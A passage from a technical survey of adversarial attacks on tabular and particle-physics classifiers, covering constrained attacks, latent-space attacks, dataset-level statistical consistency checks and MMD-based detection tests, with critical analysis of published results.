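L^*(x)&=L(f(x),y)-\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}\mathrm{penalty}(x,\omega),\\
x^{t+1}&=R_\Omega\Big(\Pi\big(x^t+\eta^t\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L^*(x^t))\big)\Big).
\end{aligned}$$

As in ordinary PGD, $\Pi$ keeps the total change within a limit. The operator $R_\Omega$ then repairs the record, for example by recalculating the total debt. The attack adjusts its step size $\eta^t$ according to its progress, so the user doesn't have to tune it.

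MOEVA needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it also works on decision trees. It is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered records and repeatedly combines and mutates the best ones. It favours records that give the correct class a low probability, differ little from the original and break few rules. CAA runs the fast CAPGD first, then the slower but more effective MOEVA. This makes CAA up to five times faster than MOEVA alone.

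Someone has to write the rules that a valid record must satisfy, unless the attack can extract them from the data. An attack called CaFA does this automatically, but Djilani and colleagues couldn't use it on their tables because it doesn't scale to so many rules. Written rules also exclude only the records that their writers thought to rule out. For example, a rule that limits ages to between 0 and 120 would allow a 95-year-old first-year student.

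*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is a CAA-based benchmark for tabular neural networks. It provides datasets with rules for valid records, and it discards altered records that break those rules. The datasets include URL, LCLD and WIDS. URL is used to distinguish phishing pages from legitimate ones and has 63 columns and 14 rules. LCLD contains more than a million loan applications, with 28 columns and nine rules. WIDS describes intensive-care patients, with 186 columns and 31 rules.

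### Foundation models for tables

A tabular foundation model can classify records from a new table without changing its weights. Developers first train it on a huge number of artificial tables. A user then gives it labelled rows from the new table as context, along with the rows to classify.

Djilani and colleagues attacked two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, and compared them with models trained on each table. The next table gives the percentage of records from the class of interest, such as phishing pages, that each model identified correctly before and after CAA. STG and TabNet are neural networks, while random forest and XGBoost are collections of decision trees.

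| Model | LCLD, clean | LCLD, CAA | URL, clean | URL, CAA | WIDS, clean | WIDS, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 93.3 | 56.9 | 77.6 | 63.6 |
| TabNet | 67.5 | 0.3 | 93.4 | 9.1 | 79.7 | 5.5 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 95.9 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 97.4 | 16.3 | 80.4 | 35.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 97.1 | 25.2 | 70.7 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 96.7 | 20.2 | 75.5 | 30.5 |

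The foundation models were about as vulnerable as XGBoost and far more vulnerable than STG. The attack fooled most models on most records even though it obeyed the rules.

The figures are upper limits on robustness, because a longer search finds more errors. On URL, increasing MOEVA's search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the two foundation models' accuracy. The search is especially important for TabICL, which still identified 82.9% of phishing pages under CAPGD, a gradient attack, so a developer who ran only that attack would have judged the model robust.

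Raising the limit on perturbation size from 0.5 to 1 made little difference to the two models on LCLD and URL. On these tables, the rules or the length of the search probably restricted the attack more than that limit did.

An attacker doesn't need access to the target either. On LCLD, records altered to fool VIME, a small neural network, reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9% and TabICL's to 8.8%, about as low as direct attacks did. Transfer was weaker in the opposite direction, with VIME keeping 47.5% accuracy on records made to fool TabPFNv2. But foundation models are convenient substitutes for the target because an attacker only has to give them some labelled rows.

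The researchers also tested a defence that replaces rows in the context with adversarial versions without changing the model's weights. On LCLD, it raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. An adversarially trained STG reached 81.5%, but that is higher than the ordinary STG's accuracy on clean records. The measure covers only one class, so a model can raise its score by assigning more records to that class, up to 100% if it assigns all of them.

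### Attacks that break the rules

An attack that violates the constraints on valid records can make a classifier look much weaker than it is. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a decision-tree model that detects network attacks. The model used four features of each connection (the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state) and had 99.7% accuracy on clean data.

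HopSkipJump, a black-box attack designed for images, changed the model's prediction on 81.8% of 1,000 connections. But it treated the category columns as ordinary numbers, so columns that should contain only 0 or 1 held values up to 247,739, and many connections had several states at once. When the researchers rounded its outputs to valid categories and whole numbers, the attack still changed 42.9% of predictions.

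They also discounted the unconstrained attack's success rate according to how far the records had moved, which reduced it from 81.8% to 0.12%. The typical distance was so large that the formula multiplied the whole success rate by about 0.0014, so 0.12% is not the share of records that were valid. The 42.9% is more useful because it comes from records with valid values.

The discount can also lead developers to think a model is more robust than it is. The researchers combined several measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100. In the worst case, the model scored 73 against the unconstrained attacks and 13 against attacks that produced valid records. The first score was high only because the test used unsuitable attacks.

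The most successful attack, A2PM, was designed for tables and changed 89.2% of predictions in less than a second. A targeted version made the model label 84.5% of malicious connections as harmless. Silva and colleagues had specified which combinations of categories the attack could use and limited changes to numerical values to 20%.

The other attacks only had rules for single columns, so they could pair one protocol with a connection state that exists only in another. The typical distance for A2PM was about 2, which is the distance added by switching one category. A record that fools the classifier may therefore describe a connection with a different protocol or state. Nobody checked whether the same network attack would still work over that connection.

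### An autoencoder for mixed columns

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder to learn which records are plausible. The autoencoder resembles those that Stutz and colleagues used for images, but it can handle numerical and categorical features together.

The encoder turns each category into a short list of numbers that it learns during training. It processes the numerical columns separately, then combines everything into a code of 8 or 16 numbers. The decoder outputs a value for each numerical column and a probability for each possible category, then picks the most likely category for each categorical column. This guarantees a valid category in every categorical column, but it doesn't enforce rules between columns or protect fields that the attacker can't change.

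For a record with numerical part $x^{\text{num}}$ and categorical part $x^{\text{cat}}$, training minimises the average of

$$\|x^{\text{num}}-\tilde x^{\text{num}}\|^2+L_{\text{cat}}(x^{\text{cat}},\tilde x^{\text{cat}})+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\alpha L_{\text{cls}}(h(z),y).$$

The first two terms penalise errors in the rebuilt record $\tilde x$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ keeps the distribution of the codes close to a standard normal. In the last term, a small classifier $h$ predicts the label $y$ from the code $z$. This encourages the encoder to place different classes in different regions and helps the rebuilt records keep the information that matters for classification. For a table of phishing and legitimate web pages, rebuilding the records lowered a classifier's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points with this term and 3.2 without it.

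To attack a record, the program encodes it as $z$ and looks for a shift $\delta$ of the code that minimises

$$\lambda\max\Big\{f_y(\tilde x)-\max_{i\ne y}f_i(\tilde x),\,0\Big\}+\|\delta\|_2^2,\qquad \tilde x=\mathrm{dec}(z+\delta).$$

Here $f_i$ is the attacked classifier's score for class $i$. The first term is positive while the correct class has the highest score and zero once another class's score reaches it. The second term keeps the shift small. The search starts from $\delta=0$ and takes up to 300 gradient steps, with $\lambda=1$ for every record.

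The fixed $\lambda$ can make the attack stop before it fools the classifier. Suppose the correct class leads by $m$, and small shifts reduce this lead linearly, with gradient $g$. As long as the lead is positive, the best shift is $\lambda g/2$, which reduces the lead by $\lambda\|g\|^2/2$. If $m$ is larger than this reduction, the attack returns a record that the classifier still labels correctly, even though a larger shift would succeed. Many versions of this attack on ordinary inputs avoid the problem by searching for a suitable constant.

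Results for Adult, a census table used to predict income, suggest that this matters in practice. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1 increased the success rate from 52% to 67% and the average size of the shift from 0.45 to 0.85. The success rates therefore do not estimate how many records have an adversarial example in latent space.

The attack also changed 4.7 of Adult's 12 columns on average, and attempts to reduce this number failed. Adding a penalty on the total change to the record cut the success rate from 51% to 29% but left the number of altered columns at about 4.6. The decoder is a likely cause, because a decoder that outputs continuous values will rarely reproduce any of Adult's four numerical columns exactly, even without an attack.

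### The outlier test and the in-distribution success rate

He and colleagues test whether each altered record is an outlier by measuring how far its code lies from the average code. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the codes vary in each direction. For the shifted code $c=z+\delta$, its square is

$$\mathrm{MD}^2(c)=(c-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(c-\mu) .$$

The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ come from the codes of the training records.

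A two-column example shows how this distance can detect unusual combinations. Suppose the columns give the length of a web address and the number of letters in it, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of 0.98. If both values are one standard deviation above average, the squared distance is about 1. If one is one standard deviation above average and the other is one standard deviation below, it is 100. Ordinary straight-line distance is the same in both cases.

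The in-distribution success rate combines this test with the usual success rate. If ASR is the attack success rate and $O_r$ the outlier rate, then

$$\mathrm{IDSR}=\mathrm{ASR}\times(1-O_r).$$

For the phishing table, PGD fooled an ordinary neural network on 96.8% of 500 records, but the test classified all of these as outliers, so PGD's in-distribution success rate was 0%. The latent attack succeeded on 98.0% with an outlier rate of 17.8%, so its in-distribution success rate was $0.980\times(1-0.178)=80.6\%$.

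The reported rates appear to be the actual shares of records that fooled the classifier and passed the test. The formula defines the outlier rate over all attacked records, so multiplying the two rates could give the wrong answer if successful attacks were more likely than failed ones to produce outliers. However, the published percentages match whole numbers of records only if the outlier rate covers successful attacks alone. Against a TabTransformer, another type of neural network, 97.0% of 500 records is 485 successes. If 82 of them were outliers, the outlier rate is 16.9%, and the remaining 403 are again 80.6% of the 500 records.

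The next table gives the TabTransformer results for all six datasets. PenDigits contains pen movements from handwritten digits, and Covertype describes patches of forest. All values are percentages.

| Dataset | PGD success | PGD outliers | PGD in-distribution success | Latent success | Latent outliers | Latent in-distribution success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76.6 | 82.5 | 13.4 | 29.0 | 9.0 | 26.4 |
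| Phishing | 99.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 16.9 | 80.6 |
| German Credit | 87.8 | 20.9 | 69.4 | 13.4 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Electricity | 61.8 | 0.0 | 61.8 | 82.8 | 2.2 | 81.0 |
| PenDigits | 73.2 | <1 | 73.0 | 97.4 | 8.6 | 89.0 |
| Covertype | 90.5 | 92.4 | 6.8 | 99.0 | 26.6 | 72.6 |

The latent attack failed most clearly on German Credit, where it succeeded on only 9.4% of records against the ordinary network, compared with 89.5% for PGD. He and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder, which they say had too few of the 1,000 applications to learn from. It reproduced 74% of the categories correctly, compared with 96% for phishing and almost 100% for Electricity. Their explanation is plausible because a decoder that has learned only common patterns may be unable to produce the unusual combinations that mislead the classifier. But they didn't test it by varying the amount of training data, and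 the fixed $\lambda$ may also have contributed.

On Electricity, where the classifier predicts whether the price will rise or fall, PGD produced no outliers, but the latent attack still did better because it fooled the classifier more often. On PenDigits, PGD had the higher in-distribution success rate against a soft decision tree (84.8% vs. 51.4%). The latent attack's advantage therefore depends on both the table and the classifier, and the results don't support the claim that latent attacks have lower outlier rates on every dataset.

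The choice of baselines also favoured the latent attack. PGD could change each value by up to 0.5, which is half a standard deviation for a numerical column, and it ignored correlations between columns. Such changes can easily break those correlations in a table with 57 numerical columns, such as the phishing table. A smaller limit might have produced fewer outliers. The comparison didn't include CAPGD or CAA, which satisfy explicit constraints on the data.

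### Problems with the outlier test

The test looks for outliers in the latent space of the same autoencoder that produced the attack. The attack penalises large shifts in the latent code, which directly limits how far it can move from a real record's code. PGD has no such penalty. A fairer test would use a separately trained model or examine the decoded records themselves.

The test also checks the shifted code $c$, but the classifier receives the decoded record. In the phishing table, the encoder reduces 86 columns to 16 numbers and discards many details. If the decoder turns an ordinary code into a record with an impossible combination of column values, the test won't detect it. *TabAttackBench* avoids this by calculating the distance from the columns directly.

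Another problem is that the test uses a single average for all classes. The autoencoder is trained to separate the classes, so the average code may lie in an empty region between them. Suppose the codes have one dimension, with half the records clustered around −3, the other half around 3, and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each cluster. A code at 0 is six standard deviations from the center of either cluster, far from any real record. But the overall average is also 0, so this code has a Mahalanobis distance of 0 and passes the test. An attack that moves records from one class towards another is likely to pass through such a region.

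The formula for the threshold appears to contain an error. He and colleagues print the condition for an outlier as

$$\mathrm{MD}(c)>\chi^2_{0.95}(k),$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the code and $\chi^2_{0.95}(k)$ is the value below which a chi-squared variable with $k$ degrees of freedom falls 95% of the time. For data that follow a bell curve, the squared distance has this distribution, so the test should use $\mathrm{MD}^2$. *TabAttackBench*, which has the same first author, prints the squared version.

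With 16 dimensions, the threshold is 26.3, so the correct test flags codes more than about 5.1 units from the average, while the printed test flags only those more than 26.3 units away. If the experiments used the printed version, many more records would have passed than should have.

The error may be only in the printed formula, but one result would be surprising if the experiments used the correct test. On Electricity, PGD fooled the TabTransformer on 309 records, and the test flagged none of them. If the codes of ordinary records follow a bell curve, the correct test should flag about 5% of them, or about 15 even among 309 unaltered records. The codes may not follow a bell curve, so this result doesn't settle which version the experiments used. Running both versions on clean records would show how strict each one is.

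A corrected test still wouldn't check whether a record keeps its class. Mathov and colleagues require the altered record to be likely given its original label, whereas the outlier test compares it with records of all classes. If the latent attack turned a risky loan application into a typical safe one, the classifier would be right to change its answer, but the in-distribution success rate would count the attack as a success. The autoencoder's small classifier $h$ could have provided a rough check, like the second classifier that Song, Kushman and colleagues used for images, but the attack doesn't use it.

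### Who could judge a record's true class

Who or what should judge the label of an altered record depends on what determines that label. PenDigits is the easiest case because a program can draw the altered pen movement and people can read the digit. The studies of generated MNIST digits used the same kind of check.

For phishing and network attacks, the label depends on what a page or connection does. A researcher could check this by building a web page with the altered features and testing whether it still collects passwords, or by sending the altered traffic through a test network and testing whether the attack still works. This would also show whether the record can exist, since an attacker may have no way to build a web page that matches an altered list of 86 numbers and categories.

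Loan applications are harder because even an expert can't know whether an imaginary applicant would repay. Dyrmishi and colleagues define plausibility partly by what a domain expert would accept, and an experienced loan officer could spot an income that doesn't fit the applicant's job. For repayment, the best available evidence is how often similar real applicants repaid. A lender with millions of past loans could estimate this, but the 1,000 applications in German Credit are too few for most combinations of fields. A second model trained on other data could fill the gaps, but it might make the same mistakes as the attacked classifier.

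An altered intensive-care record also has no real outcome, although a doctor can judge whether its measurements could belong to one patient and estimate the chance of survival. Similarly, an altered record in the Electricity dataset describes market conditions that never occurred, so there is no later price to look up.

An expert can sometimes tell whether a change raises or lowers the risk of default without knowing the exact probability. Suppose a classifier correctly predicts that an applicant will default, and an attack gets the loan approved by increasing only the amount requested. A larger loan is rarely easier to repay, so the applicant is almost certainly still a bad risk, and the approval is a real error. The same reasoning doesn't show an error in the German Credit example, where the larger loan changed the prediction from "no default" to "default", because the larger loan may have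 made the applicant a bad risk.

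## Attacks that preserve the statistics of a whole dataset

Attacks on tabular classifiers usually have to keep each record plausible. Particle physicists, however, validate their data by comparing the statistics of large sets of records. An attack that preserves those statistics will pass their checks, however far it moves individual records. Physicists use such attacks to estimate how wrong a classifier could be without anyone noticing, even though nobody is trying to sabotage their experiments.

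### What physicists compare

At the Large Hadron Collider, detectors record each collision, or event, as a row of measurements, such as the momentum and direction of the outgoing particles. Physicists train classifiers on simulated events because only a simulation records which process produced an event. They then apply the classifiers to real events, so errors in the simulation can cause errors in the results.

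Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, describe the usual safeguard, in which physicists compare real and simulated events in a control region, a part of the data where they expect almost none of the signal they are looking for. According to *Shapes are not enough*, they routinely compare the histogram of each feature and the linear correlation of each pair, but rarely compare much else. With 30 features, they would compare 30 histograms and 435 correlations, which they can estimate well from a large dataset. A joint histogram of all 30 features with ten bins per feature would have $10^{30}$ cells, nearly all of them empty.

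Nachman and Shimmin showed how this safeguard can fail. Their classifier identified jets (narrow sprays of particles) that came from a Z boson, and they trained a second network to alter the jets so that the classifier would miss them. The histograms of jet mass, momentum and classifier score in the control region still agreed with the simulation, but the search became about 25% less sensitive to a real signal.

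Nachman and Shimmin's attack kept the mass and momentum of each background jet nearly fixed. This is stricter than necessary, since physicists can check only the distribution of these values, not the true value for any one jet. They suggested limiting changes to the distribution over large batches or entire datasets instead.

### Shuffling the values of a feature

*Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack of this kind, the Random Distribution Shuffle Attack. The attack, which needs no gradients, replaces some of a record's values with random draws from the histograms of the same features over the whole dataset. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, the attack draws again, up to 100 times in the experiments.

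Each feature keeps nearly the same distribution, but the new values are unrelated to the rest of the record. When the attack shuffles every feature, the correlations between features fall to about zero. The attack therefore passes a check of individual features but fails a check of pairs of features.

The attack also doesn't check whether a record keeps its true class. One of the six test tasks was MNIST, where it shuffled up to 560 pixels independently. Shuffling 560 pixels leaves a scatter of grey dots, so the classifier isn't wrong to change its answer. Shuffling a few of a jet's 87 features is less destructive, but the histograms cover both classes, so the new values may come from the other class.

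Developers who know about the attack can partly defend against it. In *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution*, Stefanopoulos and Voskou (2025) trained networks on up to 15 million jets. Most were copies with five or ten shuffled features and the original label. The combined model correctly classified 88% of clean jets and about 72% of attacked ones.

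### How CONSERVAttack chooses its changes

CONSERVAttack, which *Shapes are not enough* presented in March 2026, also preserves the correlations. For each value in each event, it takes the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, and lists possible new values in that direction. It then calculates how each would change the statistics of the whole set, using two measures:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=\sqrt{\frac{D(p\,\|\,m)+D(q\,\|\,m)}{2}},\qquad
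\Delta_F=\frac{\|C_{\mathrm{adv}}-C_{\mathrm{clean}}\|_F}{\|C_{\mathrm{clean}}\|_F}.$$

The first is the Jensen–Shannon distance between $p$ and $q$, a feature's histograms before and after the attack. Here $m$ is the average of the two histograms, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The second is the relative change in the correlation matrix $C$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Both are zero if nothing has changed.

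The attack picks the new value with the lowest $\alpha D_{\mathrm{JS}}+\beta\Delta_F$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two measures. If every candidate would change the statistics by more than a set limit, it keeps the original value. It makes ten passes over the data and, in the main experiments, stops altering an event once the classifier's prediction changes. The formula does not limit how far the attack can move a single event.

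The researchers tested the attack on two tasks with simulated data: separating Higgs boson events from background, and distinguishing jets produced by top quark pairs from those produced by W boson pairs. They ran the attack ten times on each task, training a new network each time.

| Task | Features | Predictions changed | Jensen–Shannon distance | Relative change in correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
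| Higgs | 30 | 89% | below 0.02 in nine of ten runs | below 0.2 |
| Jets | 87 | 67.5% | 0.045 | 0.182 |

*Shapes are not enough* describes these changes as within the expected statistical uncertainties, but it sets no threshold for significance and judges the plots by eye. A short calculation suggests that the changes to the jets are larger than those uncertainties. The diagonal of a correlation matrix is always ones, so a relative change of 0.182 with 87 features means a typical change of at least 0.02 per correlation. Between two independent samples of 100,000 jets, a correlation near zero would typically differ by only about 0.0045 by chance. Samples of that size are realistic, since the full training set had about 280,000 jets. In practice, physicists also allow for known flaws in the simulation, so their checks might still pass the altered set.

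A variant of the attack preserves the statistics only in the control region, the only place physicists would compare them, and alters other events without limit. It changed nearly 80% of all predictions on the Higgs task. In the control region, the Jensen–Shannon distance was about 0.05 and the relative change in correlations was about 0.09. Much of the attack's success comes from the events it could alter without limit, so its success rate is weak evidence about the classifier.

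### Altered events that may deserve their new label

In a toy example with two features, signal events cluster around a central point and background events form a ring around them. CONSERVAttack changed the classifier's answer on 35% of the background events, mostly by moving them from the ring into the centre, so their true class may have changed too.

An event at the centre is far more likely to be signal, so these events aren't adversarial examples under the definition of Stutz and colleagues. Physicists have reason to count them as adversarial anyway, because in physics the label records which process produced the event. If a flaw in the detector moved real background events to the centre, the analysis would count them as signal, and its result would be wrong even with a perfect classifier.

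The two definitions may also give different results on the Higgs and jet tasks. Nobody measured how many of the altered events had come to look like the other class, so the 89% measures how badly the analysis could go wrong, but not how many mistakes the network makes.

### Adversarial training and a trained detector

The researchers tested two defences with attacks transferred between networks that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. On the Higgs task, the transferred events changed about 70% of predictions. (The average includes each network's own attack, which raises it slightly.)

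Adversarial training lowered the figure to between 15% and 20%. The researchers attacked the original network in ten rounds with varying settings, added the altered events to the training set after each round and trained again. The 20% is the safer estimate because it is an average over all rounds, while the 15% comes from picking the best round for each network.

The other defence is a detector, a separate network that learns to tell clean events from altered ones. It caught roughly nine in ten attacks, and only 5% to 8% still succeeded after it removed the events it flagged.

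The attack didn't use the detector, which the researchers trained afterwards on examples of the same attack. They didn't try an adaptive attack that also chooses its changes to make the detector less likely to flag them, though this would be easy to set up because the detector is an ordinary network with gradients. The 5% to 8% therefore applies only to an attack that isn't designed to evade the detector.

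The figure also leaves out the clean events that the detector rejects. On the jet task, the detector accepted about 80% of clean events at a strict setting. It accepted almost the same share of real collisions recorded in 2012, although it had trained only on simulated ones, so its false alarm rate doesn't seem to rise much on real data.

### Three signs that pass every pairwise check

A detector can recognise events from a set whose histograms and correlations have barely changed. This is possible because variables can be independent in pairs but not all together, as *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions* (Sejdinovic, Gretton and Bergsma, 2013) shows with a three-variable example.

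Suppose each row of a table contains three values, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each either $+1$ or $-1$. In the clean data, the values are independent and all eight combinations are equally common. An attacker flips $Z$ in every row where the product $XYZ$ is $-1$. This changes half the rows and makes $Z$ equal to $XY$ everywhere. Only four combinations remain, each in a quarter of the rows: $(+,+,+)$, $(+,-,-)$, $(-,+,-)$ and $(-,-,+)$.

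Each column still has equal numbers of $+1$ and $-1$. Any two columns still contain all four pairs of signs equally often, so even a complete two-way table shows no change. The averages are

$$\mathbb E[X]=\mathbb E[Y]=\mathbb E[Z]=0,\quad \mathbb E[XY]=\mathbb E[XZ]=\mathbb E[YZ]=0,\quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb E[XYZ]=1 .$$

In the clean data, the three-way product averages 0. A classifier that relies on the three-way product would change its answer on every flipped row, and no check of single features or pairs would reveal why. Anyone who calculates the product would notice the change within about 20 rows, because the chance that 20 clean rows all have a product of $+1$ is about one in a million.

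Sejdinovic and colleagues developed a statistical test for such three-way patterns. It is based on the quantity

$$\Delta_L P=P_{XYZ}-P_{XY}P_Z-P_{XZ}P_Y-P_{YZ}P_X+2P_XP_YP_Z ,$$

which is zero whenever one variable is independent of the other two taken together. For the combination $(+,+,+)$, the clean data give $\tfrac18-\tfrac38+\tfrac28=0$ and the altered data give $\tfrac14-\tfrac38+\tfrac28=\tfrac18$.

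Adding three-way checks doesn't solve the problem in general. They would have to cover 4,060 groups of three among 30 features, and 105,995 among 87. The same trick also works at any order. If the attacker makes the last of 30 signs equal to the product of the other 29, any 29 of the signs look completely independent, and the change is detectable only in the product of all 30.

A trained detector doesn't need a list of combinations to check, because it learns from examples which ones matter. But CONSERVAttack's detector had an easier task than detecting changes in the three-sign example. In that example, every altered row also occurs in clean data, so nobody can be sure from a single row that it has been altered. CONSERVAttack's detector classified physics events one at a time and still caught most of the altered ones. Many of the altered events must therefore lie where clean events are rare,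 and they may well be off the data manifold.

Another version of CONSERVAttack replaces the linear correlation with distance correlation, which is zero only if two features are independent, so it also detects curved relationships. This version changed fewer predictions, but the detector recognised its events about as well as those of the original attack. The comparison is rough because it used only 1,000 attacked test events and the two versions had different step sizes and limits. Distance correlation still compares only two features at a time, so it would also miss the three signs.

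### What full consistency would rule out

If an altered set matched the clean data in every statistic, of every order, it couldn't contain more real mistakes than the clean data. Let $E$ be the set of inputs for which the classifier's answer isn't the most likely true class. If the altered inputs $X'$ have the same distribution as the clean inputs $X$, then

$$\Pr(X'\in E)=\Pr(X\in E).$$

For an accurate classifier, this share is small. An attacker could still find single on-manifold adversarial examples, as Gilmer and colleagues did on spheres, but a set full of them would contain far more of these rare inputs than clean data does. Some statistic must therefore differ between the two sets, though it may be hard to find.

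The share of changed predictions can still be high in a fully consistent set. Turning every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat can leave the FID unchanged. Similarly, swapping the measurements of equal numbers of signal and background events leaves the set with exactly the same rows. An accurate classifier then changes nearly all its predictions, but each new prediction is correct for the measurements it receives.

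Physicists can rule out such swaps by limiting each event's change to the precision of the measurement. *MiniFool* (Flek, Janik and colleagues, 2025) penalised changes that were large compared with this precision, but its attack could shift a feature in the same direction in every event, which shows up in the feature's histogram. *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (Flek, Jungs and colleagues, 2026) combined a limit on each event's change with a penalty on changes to the histograms. In one of its three tasks, separating top-quark events from events with two W bosons, the attack could change a momentum by at most 6% and an angle by at most 0.3%.

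Under these limits, only 2% to 3% of predictions changed. A detector trained to tell altered top-quark events from clean ones had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.495, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random altered event as more suspicious than a random clean one. Flek and colleagues conclude that the altered events are statistically indistinguishable from the clean ones.

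Their other measurements contradict this. The attacked classifier's AUC for separating the two kinds of event fell from 0.842 to 0.815, with an uncertainty of about 0.001. AUC depends only on the distribution of scores within each class, so in at least one class the altered events must differ from the clean ones, even though the trained detector missed the difference. The difference is small. If the scores follow bell curves and both classes shift equally, a detector using only the classifier's score would separate altered from clean events within one class with an AUC of about 0.52.

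Calling altered data "statistically consistent" thus means only that they pass particular checks on a particular amount of data. CONSERVAttack shows that most of a classifier's predictions can change while the histograms and correlations physicists usually inspect move only slightly, so these statistics give little assurance that the classifier still works. The detector's success is strong evidence that the altered data still differ from clean data in other ways.

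## Two-sample tests on batches of inputs

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. Unlike histograms and correlations, which reveal only the changes they measure, it doesn't need a list of features or combinations to check. For a classifier, one set contains trusted clean inputs and the other is a batch of recent queries. An alarm means that the batch as a whole is unusual, but it doesn't show which inputs were altered, or whether any were.

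### Maximum mean discrepancy and the permutation test

Most of these tests use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a kernel $k$, a formula that scores how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-y\|^2/\sigma^2}$ is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$. Let $x$ and $x'$ be independent draws from the clean distribution $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ independent draws from the distribution $Q$ of the batch. Then

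$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)] .$$

If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With the Gaussian kernel and many others, it is zero only in that case, so a test with unlimited data could detect any difference.

As a simple example, suppose the kernel $k$ is 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. The squared MMD is then the sum of the squared differences between the frequencies of each possible input. In the example of the three signs, the clean data contain eight combinations with frequency 1/8, and the altered data contain four with frequency 1/4. The squared MMD is $8\times(1/8)^2=1/8$, so it detects a change that comparing pairs of signs cannot. This kernel is useless for photographs, because no two are identical. The choice of kernel therefore determines how many inputs a test needs.

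With finite samples, the estimated MMD differs from zero even between two clean sets. A permutation test estimates how large it could be by chance. The test repeatedly pools the clean inputs with the batch, shuffles them, splits them into two sets of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD. If the batch is clean, the real split is equivalent to a random one. With 100 shuffles and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test raises an alarm only if the real MMD is among the five largest of the 101 values.

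This limit on false alarms holds for any kernel, as long as the inputs are independent. But the kernel affects the test's power, the probability of an alarm when the distributions differ. A test with a poor kernel seldom raises an alarm, so the absence of one is weak evidence that a batch is clean.

### Confident detection and a blind test

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples must be detectable in this way. They reasoned that an attacked input still belongs to its original class, but attacked inputs as a group can't follow the distribution the classifier learned, because the classifier would then label them correctly. The argument applies to a set of inputs, not to any single one, and does not establish how large the set must be.

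They applied an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel to three datasets: MNIST digits, DREBIN (Android apps, described by 955 yes-or-no features) and MicroRNA (blood samples from people with and without breast cancer, described by five measurements). The table gives the smallest number of attacked inputs for which the test raised an alarm in all 200 trials, which they called confident detection. The saliency map attack changes a few features by a large amount, and the decision-tree attack changes only the features needed to reach a different branch.

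| Data | Fast gradient sign | Saliency map | Linear classifier attack | Decision-tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | not detected with 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | not tested | 50 |

Some of these attacks were easy to detect. The fast gradient sign method gives DREBIN's binary features fractional values, which a one-line check could reject. On MNIST it changed pixels by up to 0.275, more than a quarter of the brightness range. The decision-tree attack, by contrast, changed about one pixel per digit, and its MMD from the training images was 0.1, no higher than the 0.105 for clean test images.

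A large MMD also doesn't always indicate an attack. Reducing the resolution of the digits raised it to 2.159, compared with 0.603 for the strongest fast gradient sign attack.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test with a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,\ell(x') .$$

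The loss $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong, and the program searches for a suitable constant $c$. The attack was not designed to evade the test, but the test still did not detect it with 100 attacked images, or with 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

The small size of the changes largely explains the disagreement. Attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network moved images an average straight-line distance of 0.169, or about 0.8 of a step per pixel value on the 256-step scale. Unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs are typically more than ten units apart. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels depends only on the distances between images, which the attack hardly changes.

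The comparison may also have made detection harder than it would be in practice. The 10,000 attacked images were the entire test set, so the clean images were either training images or the unaltered originals. If they were the originals, each attacked image had a near-identical counterpart in the clean set. The two sets would then be more alike than two independent clean samples, and the permutation test would almost never detect a difference. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would need significant changes to detect adversarial examples.

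### A better kernel, tuned power and dependent inputs

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the Gaussian test's failure on CIFAR-10. They attributed it to how researchers had applied MMD rather than to MMD itself. Their own test, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), makes three changes.

The kernel no longer relies on pixels alone. SAMMD passes each image through a trained classifier and takes the features from the layer just before the output. Its kernel is

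$$k(x,y)=\big[(1-\epsilon_0)\,s(x,y)+\epsilon_0\big]\,q(x,y),$$

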